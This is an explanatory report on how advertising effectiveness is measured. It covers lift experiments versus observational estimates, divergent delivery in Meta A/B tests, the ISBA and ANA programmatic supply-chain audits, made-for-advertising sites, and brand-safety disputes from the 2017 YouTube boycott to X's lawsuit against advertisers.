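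In a 2019 *Marketing Science* paper, Gordon and colleagues tested several versions of matching and regression on 15 campaigns from 2015. They estimated each campaign's lift without its control group, then compared the estimate with the experimental result. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

The errors were also hard to predict. For the retailer with the 73% lift, one method estimated 74%. In another campaign the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. A third campaign also had a true lift of 2.4%, but most methods wrongly indicated that the advertisements had reduced purchases. Without an experiment, an analyst could not have known which of these cases applied.

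The researchers picked those 15 campaigns for their suitability, so the campaigns may not be typical. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 experiments chosen to represent large American tests on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. It also used far better data, with more than 5,000 facts about each person, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely that person was to respond. Besides matching, it tried double machine learning, which predicts both who will see an advertisement and who will buy, then looks for a relationship between the errors in the two predictions.

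| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, matching | Median lift, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 64% | 24% |

An error of this size would matter a great deal to the shoe retailer. If 2,700 purchases would have happened anyway, a 5% lift means 135 extra sales at an advertising cost of $370 each, while a 24% lift means 648 extra sales at $77 each.

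Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. To correct for how the software selected who saw the ads, an analyst would need the information the system had in each auction, and platforms typically don't keep those records because storing them would be expensive. Advertisers and outside measurement firms have less data than the researchers did, so they are unlikely to do better. The corrections worked somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

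### Predicting lift from past experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer have since found a more promising use for the data. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), they treat each past experiment as one example and train a model to predict its result, instead of trying to correct for differences between individuals. The model uses facts about the campaign, such as its budget, its audience, the share of people who saw it and the number who bought after clicking. It can then estimate the effect of a campaign that had no control group.

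Attributed sales are useful here even though they are biased. If past experiments showed that advertising caused 30% of the attributed sales in one kind of campaign and 80% in another, the model could learn to discount the attributed sales in each kind accordingly, even if the reason for the difference were unknown.

The researchers trained the model on 2,226 results from 998 experiments (many experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases). They tested it on experiments excluded from training, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For incremental conversions per dollar, the model scored 0.88, compared with 0.19 for counting conversions within seven days of a click.

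Despite its poor score, that raw count put campaigns in nearly the right order and overstated incremental conversions by only a third on average. At that rate, the shoe retailer's $50 would become about $67, so its actual figure of $167 would be an unusually bad case. However, the average mixes page views with purchases, and Meta's default report also counts some people who saw an advertisement without clicking.

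The gain was also smaller when the researchers looked at decisions about whether to keep a campaign. They assumed that a manager keeps a campaign if its return passes some threshold. A manager using the model would make a different decision from one using the experiment's result in 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for a manager using the raw count.

The model has to be trained on many relevant experiments to predict well. Its R² was 0.37 with 50 training examples and 0.81 with 1,600, but fell to 0.72 for advertisers absent from the training data. Leaving travel companies out of the training data lowered the score for travel companies by 25 percentage points, and predicting across years lowered the score by 21. A platform that relied on such a model would therefore have to keep running real experiments. The scores may be slightly too high because the researchers calculated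 some of the predictors and the true effects from the same people, although they argue that the large samples make this a minor problem.

Moakler works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer were once part-time employees of Facebook and now hold positions at Amazon, whose advertising business uses a version of the model.

### Incremental conversions as a bidding goal

Meta now lets advertisers make incremental conversions the goal of a campaign. With this option, Meta counts only the sales it estimates would not have happened without the advertising, and its software optimizes for those sales. Loomer (2025), in *Incremental Attribution Explained*, says Meta announced the option in the fall of 2024 and introduced it the following spring. Under the default rule, according to Logical Position's *Beyond Last Click*, Meta counts a sale if the customer clicked one of the advertiser's advertisements in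 the previous seven days or saw one in the previous day.

Incremental attribution addresses the problem that eBay's experiments exposed, but advertisers have to click a link marked "See more options" to find it, according to Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details*.

A Meta representative told AdExchanger that the option doesn't require withholding advertisements from anyone. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta trained the system on thousands of past campaigns. Gordon and colleagues say it uses approaches similar to theirs, though Meta developed it independently. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend* gives a different account, in which Meta compares people who saw the advertisements with people who did not. Without random assignment, this would be the same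 comparison that produced 316% instead of 73%.

Even if the system closely resembles the researchers' model, their results don't show that it bids well. Their model predicts a campaign's total effect, but bidding software has to judge which people an advertisement will persuade, and it could get the total right and still pick the wrong people. Bidding for predicted incremental sales may also produce campaigns unlike the ones in the training data, and the model's predictions were weaker for such campaigns.

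Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports an average improvement of 20% among advertisers who tried the option. That figure would be impressive if it came from lift tests, but much less so if it came from the system's own count. An advertiser could check by running the default and incremental goals side by side, each with its own control group, and comparing the extra sales per dollar.

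Google has made lift tests available to smaller advertisers by lowering the minimum spend. But a cheaper test is also less precise. At a tenth of the size, the shoe retailer's test would show 30 extra purchases, with a margin of error of about 47.

### Tests that compare two advertisements

To find out which of two advertisements is better, advertisers usually run an A/B test, in which the platform splits the audience at random and uses a different advertisement for each half. There is normally no control group.

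When Facebook tests two versions of an advertisement, it splits users at random, but its software still decides who within each half sees the advertisement. It may show one version mostly to young people and the other mostly to older people. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz argued in 2025 that it prevents such tests from isolating the effect of the advertisement, because the result also depends on who saw it.

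The better advertisement can even lose. Suppose the shoe retailer tests advertisements A and B on regular customers and newcomers:

| | Regular customers who buy | Newcomers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing A | 5% | 2% |
| After seeing B | 4% | 1% |
| Without advertising | 3% | 0.5% |

Ad A does better than ad B with both newcomers and regular customers. But the software chooses who sees each ad to get more clicks, and newcomers happen to like A's picture, so 80% of the people who see A are newcomers. For B, 80% are regular customers. Overall, 2.6% of the people who see A buy something, compared with 3.4% for B, so B wins the test.

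Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common such differences are. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, so the paper is the closest thing to a reply from the company. They examined 181,890 A/B tests and compared the people reached by each version on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses internally to summarize a person for advertising. In 22% of the comparisons, the difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap.

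They reply that this is intentional. If the retailer runs B after the test, the software will again show it mostly to regular customers, so the test is a fair preview of the results. They call it "precisely the information an advertiser needs to make decisions".

That is true if the retailer wants to forecast its attributed sales on Meta. It isn't true if the retailer plans to use the winning picture in a catalog, wants to learn which message persuades people, or cares about incremental sales. In the example, A causes 1.6 extra purchases per hundred people who see it, and B only 0.9. B wins by reaching people who would have bought shoes anyway. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that A/B tests don't show which version has the larger incremental effect. Giving each advertisement its own control group would show this, although the two audiences could still differ.

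The paper also disputes the claim that advertisers can do nothing about divergent delivery. Tests showed no sign of it when both versions had the same goal, audience, budget, bidding method and placements, and strict settings left the software less room to choose. But only three of the 181,890 tests met all these conditions. Another 17 found over two years, and one run for the paper, also showed no imbalance. The evidence is encouraging but thin, and almost no advertiser currently runs tests this way.

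### Whether a platform can grade itself

Meta sells the advertising, assigns the control group and counts the advertisers' sales. It earns more if advertisers believe the advertising works, which is a good reason to be suspicious of its results.

The random assignment itself seems sound. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 lift tests on the same 86 characteristics and found a meaningful difference between the test and control groups in only 0.16% of comparisons, compared with 22% for A/B tests. The earlier Facebook studies found nothing wrong with the assignment either. All these checks used Facebook's data, and its employees often co-wrote the studies, but the company also let the researchers publish unflattering results. In *Close Enough?*, for example, about 40% of the lifts for purchases and other late steps were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

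Meta also has a practical reason to do the measurement itself. It can follow a logged-in person across devices and can identify which advertisement would have replaced the one it withheld. An outside firm would struggle to do either.

Even when a test splits users fairly, the platform can report the results incorrectly. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed a fault in its testing system that had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures for about a year. Gordon and colleagues were unaffected because they took their data from an earlier stage of the system, which ordinary advertisers can't do.

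Meta also sets the definitions used in its attribution reports. In *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*, Berberi, an executive at an advertising software company, says Meta changed what counts as a click in early 2026 and cut the viewing time required for a video view to count as engaged from ten seconds to five. Changes like these can alter the reported cost of a sale even if customers behave the same way.

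Outside measurement firms have a commercial interest in advertisers distrusting the platforms' numbers. In *Incremental Attribution on Meta*, Lee objects that Meta measures only what it can track, so it may miss sales on Amazon or in shops. The objection is reasonable, but he makes it on the blog of WorkMagic, which sells measurement to the same advertisers. Haus, whose experiments on Performance Max gave mixed results, also sells its tests.

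An advertiser with enough sales can avoid relying on either by running its own regional test, as eBay did.

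## Audits of where open-web advertising money goes

Meta handles the whole process of selling an ad itself, but the companies that sell advertising on the open web each record only their own part of a sale. An advertiser that wants to know how much of a dollar reached a newspaper has to collect those records and match them for each impression. Two trade associations of advertisers, ISBA in the United Kingdom and the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) in the United States, have tried to do this.

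### The British audit

ISBA commissioned PwC to trace the spending of 15 advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, with 12 publishers, including The Guardian and The Telegraph. According to ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), obtaining the data took more than a year, largely because companies were unsure who could release it. A single data set for one part of one supply chain could need approval from four parties. The records used different formats for dates and currencies, and different names for revenue.

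Between January 1 and March 20, 2020, these advertisers bought 267 million impressions from these publishers. PwC could match only 31 million, or 12%, across the companies' records. For the matched impressions, publishers received an average of 51% of what advertisers paid, and identifiable fees took 34%. The other 15% left the buying software but did not appear in the selling software's records. ISBA called this the "unknown delta".

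ISBA could not say where that money went. It might have gone on hidden fees, resale between technology companies or currency conversion. The delta might also partly reflect estimates PwC made where data was incomplete. In individual supply chains, it ranged from zero to 86%.

The 51% also depends on the averaging method. ISBA weighted each of 290 supply chains equally, regardless of how much money went through it. If each of the 12 publishers is weighted equally instead, the average is 58%.

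Only 19% of the advertisers' impressions went to these 12 publishers, so PwC traced about 2% of everything the advertisers bought. The average advertiser's ads appeared on more than 40,000 sites, most of them less prestigious, and PwC expected worse results there.

PwC repeated the study in 2022 with 11 advertisers, a standard permission letter and an agreed list of data fields. MediaPost reports that PwC matched 58% of impressions this time. *Programmatic Advertising's "Unknown Delta" Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study* (Cross-Kovoor, 2023) gives the unknown delta as 3%. Poor records probably explain much of the original 15%, although the two samples differed.

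### The American audit

ANA began planning its own study in July 2020 and published the full results in December 2023. The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) reports that 67 member companies wanted to take part, but 46 could not overcome legal and other obstacles to getting data about their own campaigns. Data collection started eight months after recruitment began. The 21 companies that took part spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023.

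The Trade Desk and Amazon, which both run major buying platforms, did not participate. Google either declined to supply data from its exchange, whose fees later became an issue in court, or could not do so in time.

Kroll, an investigations firm working for ANA, interviewed 35 people, mostly at intermediaries, about why advertisers knew so little. One reason was that each contract usually covered only one step. The advertiser had a contract with its agency, the agency with the buying platform, and so on. The advertiser therefore often had no right to know what the later companies charged. Many buyers also did not know what impression-level logs were.

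### One dollar in each audit

The table shows where 100 cents of spending goes. The British figures start with the advertiser's payment to its agency, while the American ones start when the money enters the buying software.

| Step | United Kingdom, 2020 | United States, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 100 | 100 |
| Agency fee | −7 | Not counted |
| Buying platform's fee | −8 | −8 |
| Data and other tools for the buyer | −10 | −8 |
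| Untraced | −15 | 0 |
| Selling-side fees | −9 | −13 |
| **Publisher receives** | **51** | **71** |
| Impressions whose visibility nobody could measure | Not counted | −15 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | Not counted | −10 |
| Impressions not visible on screen | Not counted | −9.5 |
| Invalid traffic, such as bots | Not counted | −0.5 |
| **Left for impressions that pass every check** | **Not counted** | **36** |

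Publishers' share is much higher in the American audit than in the British one, mostly because the two audits include different things. Excluding the agency fee and the untraced money from the British total would raise publishers' share to 65%.

The ANA study reports no untraced money because it used only impressions that could be matched one by one in the buyer's and seller's records. It also dropped impressions for which the selling platform could not disclose its fee. Two technology companies processed the advertisers' data. The second company's data had an unknown delta, or untraced share, of 17%, so the study left it out of the fee calculation, though the individual fees in the two data sets agreed to within two percentage points.

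ANA concludes that the delta, the spending auditors couldn't attribute, represents missing data rather than missing money. The second British audit supports this conclusion, but a study that discards unmatched impressions can't show what happened to the money spent on them.

Some of the 64 cents excluded from the final 36 goes to fees for useful services, and ANA estimates that advertisers could put about a quarter of open-web spending to better use. The 15 cents for unmeasured impressions is uncertain, because some apps and video players don't run the code that checks whether an advertisement is visible. If those impressions were as good as the measured ones, the final amount would be about 46 cents.

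### Made-for-advertising sites

A made-for-advertising site exists mainly to show advertisements. Its owner buys visitors cheaply, often through sensational links on social networks or at the bottom of news articles, then shows them enough advertisements to earn more than the visitors cost. The content is usually generic. A visitor may have to click through a slide show where each page has new advertisements, and the advertisements on the screen keep refreshing.

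These sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending in the part of the data that ANA checked for them. Every advertiser bought ads on them, and the share of spending ranged from 0.13% to 42%.

The sites do well on the measures buyers commonly give their software. By the industry standard, a display advertisement is viewable if at least half of it is on screen for one second, which is easy on a page full of advertisements. Videos that play automatically with the sound off have high completion rates. The visitors are mostly real people, so bot filters don't remove them, and the content is usually bland enough to pass brand-safety checks. According to ANA, an impression also costs 25% less than on other sites.

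Suppose the shoe retailer tells its buying software to find viewable impressions as cheaply as possible. A newspaper charges $4 per thousand impressions, of which 70% are viewable, and a made-for-advertising site charges $3, of which 80% are viewable. A thousand viewable impressions cost $5.71 at the newspaper and $3.75 at the other site, so the software buys from the other site.

But the retailer wanted to sell shoes. ANA cites an estimate by Jounce Media, a research firm, that advertisements on made-for-advertising sites are at least 50% less likely than average to be credited with a sale. If it takes 10,000 impressions in the newspaper to produce one attributed sale, it takes about 20,000 on a made-for-advertising site. The software has met its stated goal at a lower price, but each sale costs the retailer $60 instead of the $40 it would cost through the newspaper.

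Software given a sales target would have favoured the newspaper in this example, provided it had enough sales to learn from. Attributed sales are also a flawed measure, as eBay discovered, but they are closer to what a retailer wants than an ad being on screen for a second.

ANA says the sites' scores and low prices make them attractive to bidding algorithms. This is a reasonable inference from how the software works, but ANA did not run an experiment to measure how much of the spending resulted from it. The sites' share of spending also varied by exchange, from less than 1% on some to 70% on at least one. ANA attributes this variation to different rules for accepting publishers.

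People also chose poor goals for the software, often because their pay encouraged it. Kroll found that agencies' performance payments often depended on how much they saved the client. One agency consultant said he would drop a selling platform that was 20% more expensive without finding out what the extra money bought. An advertiser that rewards its agency for buying cheap impressions can expect the agency to set the same goal for the software.

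Checking made-for-advertising sites by hand did not reliably help. Jounce found that many of them showed no advertisements to people who typed in the address directly, but filled the page with them for visitors who arrived through a paid link. Private marketplaces, where the seller invites the buyers, were not much safer than open auctions. Made-for-advertising sites received 14% of spending in private marketplaces and 19% in open auctions.

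A list of approved sites works better than trying to block each bad one, because new sites appear every day. In 2017, JPMorgan Chase cut the number of sites carrying its advertisements from 400,000 a month to between 5,000 and 10,000, and its performance measures did not decline. General Motors tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 sites and also found no harm. The 21 advertisers in the ANA's study used an average of 44,000 sites, although 3,000 sites supplied 86% of impressions.

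The 15% figure depends on a list of about 4,500 sites from one company, DeepSee.io, and the industry had no agreed definition of such sites at the time. The ANA also accepts that some advertisers seeking immediate sales may find these sites worthwhile.

### Later results, up to mid-2026

Advertisers largely stopped buying from made-for-advertising sites once they knew about them. Before the Association of National Advertisers published its first results in June 2023, only 8% of companies in its survey tracked their spending on these sites. By that autumn, 21% did, and agencies and technology firms had begun selling tools to block the sites.

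ANA turned the study into a regular benchmark in 2024. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* puts these sites' median share of spending at 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025, although some advertisers still spent up to 28.7% there. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) puts the share at 0.4% to 0.6% throughout 2025, then 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. It warns that "AI slop", content that AI systems can produce very cheaply, is a growing part of the problem.

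The other losses have been harder to reduce. The next table compares the 2023 study with the first quarter of 2026, in cents per dollar. The 2026 figure for unmeasured impressions is 100 minus the other amounts.

| Where the dollar went | 2023 study | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 29 | 25.9 |
| Unmeasured impressions | 15 | 16.2 |
| Impressions not visible on screen | 9.5 | 13.3 |
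| Made-for-advertising sites | 10 | 1.1 |
| Invalid traffic | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Impressions that pass every check | 36 | 43.3 |

The amount in the last row rose by 7.3 cents, while spending on made-for-advertising sites fell by 8.9 cents. Fees also fell, but more of each dollar went to impressions that failed the visibility check or that nobody could measure.

The types of advertising changed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough. Streaming television made up 47.5% of the spending in early 2026, and ANA does not count any television as made for advertising. Even if the 1.1 cents came entirely from the rest of the spending, these sites would account for only about 2 cents of each dollar in that portion.

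In August, ANA (2026) reported that the share of spending that reached good impressions had risen to a record 45.1% in the second quarter. The share spent on ads that were not visible fell to 10.1%, but fees rose to 27.2%. The record was only slightly above the 43.9% for 2024, and the share reaching good impressions had dropped to 36.3% in the last quarter of 2025, almost back to its 2023 level.

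ANA also ranks advertisers by the percentage of their money that reaches good impressions and compares the top half with the bottom half. In the second quarter, the figures were 52.3% for the top half and 31.1% for the bottom half. This ranking makes some gap inevitable, but the top half also used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps and lost less than half as much to unmeasured impressions.

In the first quarter, the better half of advertisers also paid less per impression, and ANA argued that pursuing quality lowers prices. A quarter later, the better half paid more, $7.90 per thousand impressions compared with $6.55. In both quarters it paid less per thousand good impressions, which is the more relevant comparison for an advertiser.

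Advertisers have also found it easier to get their data. In the first quarter of 2026, 66 of the 86 companies that had asked their suppliers for benchmark data had received it, compared with 21 of 67 in the original study. But these companies had all chosen to seek the data, so other advertisers may be doing worse.

### Bots and the firms that count them

Invalid traffic includes bots that load pages automatically, hijacked devices, and pages that a browser loads before anyone asks to see them. In the 2023 study it made up 0.78% of impressions and cost the advertisers just under $1 million of their $123 million. By the second quarter of 2026 it was down to 0.1% of spending.

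These figures count only the invalid traffic that someone detected. ANA relied on classifications by three verification firms, DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle Moat, which advertisers pay to check their impressions. A firm's filter and its report are likely to miss the same invalid traffic. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 available impressions would go to bots, and a firm recognizes 40 of them and blocks them before the auction. If it checks the remaining 960 impressions the same way afterwards, it will report no bots, although 10 got through.

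A low rate is also plausible because publishers, selling platforms and buying platforms all filter traffic before the advertiser pays, and the companies in the study were probably more careful than most. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that audits measurement, had accredited all three firms. The council usually sees rates of 1% to 3% for larger advertisers and publishers, and 29 marketers in an ANA poll reported about 2% on average. Those rates also come from detection tools, so they exclude any bots the tools miss.

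ANA recommends checking one firm's results against another's, which helps if the two firms miss different bots. A more direct test would be to send known bots to pages with ads and count how many each firm blocks or reports. ANA's study did not include such a test, so its low rate is weak evidence that the filters work.

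## The 2017 YouTube boycott and the disputes that followed

The verification firms that count bots also sell brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that would harm the advertiser's reputation. Brand safety became national news in Britain in 2017, when The Times of London found advertisements for well-known brands on extremist YouTube videos.

### The withdrawals

In February 2017, The Times reported that advertisements for dozens of large companies and several parts of the British government were running beside extremist material (Fortune, 2017). A further investigation in March found such advertisements on videos by hate preachers, anti-Semites and rape apologists. *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads* (Degun, 2017) reports that the government, Transport for London, the Financial Conduct Authority, The Guardian, Channel 4 and L'Oréal then suspended their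 YouTube advertising.

On March 17, Google's executives had to explain themselves at the Cabinet Office. Reuters (2017) quoted the prime minister's spokesman, who wanted reassurance that Google had "the technical expertise to stop our adverts appearing in the wrong places".

The advertising agency Havas withdrew all 240 of its British clients from Google's sites. Havas spent about £35 million a year with Google, a fifth of its British digital spending, according to The Algemeiner's *Major Global Ad Agency Pulls UK Clients From Google Websites* (2017). It complained that Google would not guarantee to classify videos quickly enough. Among other agencies, Silicon UK reports, Publicis was reviewing its relationship with Google, and WPP wrote to its major clients to ask what they wanted to do.

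By March 21, more than 250 companies had suspended their advertising, and Volkswagen, Toyota and Tesco were joining them, according to *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content* (Mostrous, 2017). AT&T and Verizon followed in the United States.

### Why nobody had chosen the placements

Software had placed these companies' ads on extremist videos without any of the advertisers asking for such videos or anyone at Google matching them by hand. An advertiser on YouTube could describe the people it wanted to reach, and the software then bid to show them ads on whatever they watched. Suppose a carmaker wants to reach men in their thirties who have been reading car reviews, and one of them watches a football clip in the morning and a hate preacher's sermon in the evening. The software will bid about the same amount both times, because he is the same potential customer, unless someone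 or something has labeled the sermon as unsuitable before the auction. People were uploading far more video than Google's staff could watch, so many videos had no such label.

The advertisers also had little chance of noticing. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that advertisers learn a lot about the demographics of their audience "but not much about the content on the websites". Silicon UK cites an estimate that the extremists had earned about £250,000, at roughly £6 per thousand viewers, which implies about 42 million views. If the 250 companies had paid all of it in equal parts, each would have lost £1,000, too little for a marketing department to spot in a monthly report. The people who saw the advertisements had mostly gone looking for the videos and were unlikely to complain to the advertisers. A reporter could find the problem in an afternoon by searching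 for extremist videos and writing down which brands appeared, but the advertisers could not have found it in their own figures.

### Google's response and its revenue

Matt Brittin, who ran Google's business in Europe, apologized publicly. Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, promised tools that would let advertisers "more easily and consistently manage where their ads appear", according to IBTimes UK. Google changed its default settings to exclude more material, let advertisers block a site or channel across all their campaigns, and said it would hire more reviewers. In April 2017 it stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. This left fewer channels to check, but it also cut off the advertising income of many small video makers who had broken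 no rule.

The boycott hardly shows in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2017, the first full quarter after the withdrawals, was $26.0 billion. This was 21% more than a year earlier, compared with growth of 22% in the first quarter. A loss of $200 million would have lowered the growth rate by only about one percentage point, so the boycott may have cost Google a good deal of money without noticeably changing these figures. Havas's £35 million a year was about 0.04% of Alphabet's revenue.

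The auction also limits the seller's losses from a boycott. In the second-price example, three bidders value an impression at 6, 4 and 3 cents, and the shoe retailer wins and pays 4. If the retailer leaves, the bank wins and pays 3, so the platform loses only one cent of the 4 the retailer used to pay. A boycott has to remove most of the high bidders before the platform loses close to what the boycotters used to spend.

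### Later episodes, from 2019 to 2025

AT&T kept its ads off YouTube for almost two years and resumed advertising there in January 2019. It pulled them again a month later, after the video blogger Matt Watson showed that men were leaving sexual comments under ordinary videos of children, and that YouTube's recommendations led from one such video to the next. Nestlé and Disney also paused their advertising. YouTube turned off comments on most videos featuring children.

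The Facebook boycott of July 2020 protested the company's rules on hate speech more than particular ad placements. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising for a month, and more than a thousand did. Facebook's revenue that quarter still rose by 22%. Its hundred largest advertisers accounted for only 16% of its revenue, and most of the rest came from millions of small businesses that had no better place to advertise. Facebook did make concessions, including an outside audit of its brand-safety controls, and that September it agreed with YouTube, Twitter and the advertisers on common definitions of harmful content.

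Twitter depended much more on big brands. Many of them paused their advertising after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, including content moderators. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the advocacy group Media Matters published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on the platform, by then called X. Apple, IBM and Disney were among the companies that stopped advertising there, and Musk swore at the departing advertisers on stage. X sued Media Matters, arguing that it had engineered the pairings and that almost no ordinary user had seen them. That may be right, but it would not have reassured the brands, because a screenshot in a newspaper can reach millions of people who never saw the original page.

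In February 2025, eight years after The Times's reports, advertisers were still learning from outsiders where their advertisements ran. Adalytics, a small firm that studies advertising technology, reported that major brands' advertisements had appeared on a free image-sharing site that hosted child sexual abuse material. Some of those advertisers were paying verification firms to prevent such placements. Two American senators wrote to Google, Amazon and the verification firms to demand an explanation, and Amazon said it had blocked the site.

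### Companies that fund misinformation sites

A newspaper investigation can show that bad placements occur but not how common they are. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) measures how common they are on websites that publish misinformation. It uses records from 2019 to 2021, collected by a service that visited about 10,000 sites a day and noted the advertisements it found. The data include 5,485 sites, 42,595 advertisers and about 9.5 million instances of a company appearing on a site. The researchers classified 1,276 of the sites as misinformation, using ratings from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index and lists from earlier research.

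About three-quarters of the misinformation sites carried advertising. Among American sites that NewsGuard rated, 2.7% of the misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with 25% of the others. The share of advertisers that appeared on at least one misinformation site ranged from 46% to 82% across the industries the researchers examined.

They then compared buying methods among each year's hundred most active advertisers. In an average week, 79.8% of those that used automated advertising platforms appeared on a misinformation site, compared with 7.74% of those that didn't. The gap remained large after they accounted for industry and trends over time.

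Part of the difference probably comes from the number of sites that software uses. Suppose one site in every hundred publishes misinformation. A company that picks eight sites at random has an 8% chance of landing on at least one of them, and a company whose software picks 160 has an 80% chance, even if the software judges each site as well as a person would. But advertisers use the software to reach thousands of sites, so the extra exposure still results from buying this way. The comparison also records only whether a company appeared in a given week, not how much it spent, so a company that appeared once counts the same as one that appeared on a hundred sites.

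Ahmad and colleagues also surveyed 442 executives and managers recruited through two universities' executive education programs. The managers knew that the problem was common. On average they guessed that 64% of companies advertised on misinformation sites, while the actual figure for the most active advertisers was 55%. But they underestimated the role of automated buying. They guessed that 44.5% of the companies that used the platforms appeared on such sites, when the actual figure was 79.8%.

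Only 20% of the managers believed that their own company's advertisements had appeared there. Some managers asked the researchers to check, and about 81% of the companies found in the data had advertisements that appeared there. The two percentages describe different groups, since the second leaves out firms that advertise too little to show up in the records, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. Of the managers who learned that their company's advertisements had appeared there, 62% said they were surprised.

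How much a company loses when its advertisements appear on misinformation sites depends on how its customers react. The researchers offered 4,039 Americans a $25 gift card from a company of their choice, then told some of them that the company's advertisements had recently appeared on such sites. In the control group, 4% changed their choice. The share was 13 percentage points higher among those told about the advertisements, and 10 points higher among those also told that platforms place most such advertisements, so this explanation helped the companies only a little. Those who switched gave up about $10 of value by their own ratings. Shoppers seldom learn this information just before they pay, so the real loss of sales is likely to be much smaller unless a newspaper or a campaign group spreads the news.

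### Block lists, content categories and verification

An advertiser that wants to avoid such sites can give its buying software an exclusion list, or block list, of sites where the software must not buy ads, or an inclusion list of the only sites where it may. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using lists from NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. A block list of these sites is always a little out of date, as it is for low-quality sites built to attract advertising.

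Lists of sites don't help much on YouTube or Facebook, where a single site holds both football clips and sermons. Advertisers there choose among content categories that the platform defines, and software assigns each video or post to a category. Verification firms do similar work on the open web. They rate a page before the auction so that the buying software can decline to bid, or report afterwards where the advertisements ran. A firm that gives a whole site one rating will miss an illegal image on one of its pages. If the firm uses the same rating in its report, the image will be missing from the report too, as happens with bots.

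The crudest tool is a list of words, such as "attack", "shooting" or "death". The software does not bid on any page that contains one of them. This keeps an airline's ads off reports of plane crashes, but it also blocks an article about preventing heart attacks. News publishers suffer most, since serious news often contains such words. Suppose a newspaper sells a million impressions a day at $4 per thousand, and 30% of them are on pages with a blocked word. If the remaining bidders pay only $1 per thousand for those, the newspaper loses $900 of its $4,000 a day. In 2020 many advertisers blocked the word "coronavirus" when it was the main subject readers were looking for.

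CHEQ estimated in 2019 that word lists cost American news publishers $2.8 billion a year, but it sells an alternative to them and had an obvious interest in a high estimate. The advertisers' money also goes to other pages instead, which may well be less useful to readers than the news. The IAB had warned against blocking whole categories or keywords as early as 2018.

### The closure of GARM and X's lawsuit

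A single advertiser has little power over a platform, so the advertising industry tried to agree on common demands. This account comes mainly from the *Complaint* (2026) against three advertising agencies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. In 2018 the six largest agency groups set up a joint body, which published two documents. Its Brand Safety Floor described content that no advertiser should support. Its Brand Suitability Framework graded other content as low, medium or high risk and let each advertiser decide whether to advertise beside it. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which took over both documents and pressed the platforms to adopt them. GARM added misinformation to the floor in June 2022.

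Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) of trying to control online speech in July 2024. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and several of its members the next month, alleging that they had used GARM to organize a boycott that cost X billions of dollars. Within days the WFA announced that it would close GARM.

On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit, holding that X's allegations would not amount to an antitrust claim even if they were true, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. She did not decide whether the advertisers had acted together. Competition law compensates a company for harm from reduced competition, and X had not shown any, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*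 (2026) explains. A company can lose customers even in a perfectly competitive market. The same federal district court in Texas dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, partly because Rumble had filed it in the wrong place.

X appealed. It settled with the WFA on July 29, and the WFA promised not to revive GARM or set up anything like it (Engadget, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). This was a large concession, because the WFA had won in court four months earlier. X kept up its appeal against Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other companies, arguing in a filing that Boyle "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers" (quoted in Koenig, 2026, *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ. To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). The Justice Department filed a brief on X's side in August. The companies replied that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after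 Musk took over (Perlman, 2026, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The appeal was still open in early November 2026.

### The FTC's conditions on agencies

The FTC has had more success than X, and without a trial. When the agency group Omnicom sought to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC approved the deal with conditions. Under the final order of September 2025, Omnicom may not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, except at the "express and individualized direction" of a client (FTC, 2025).

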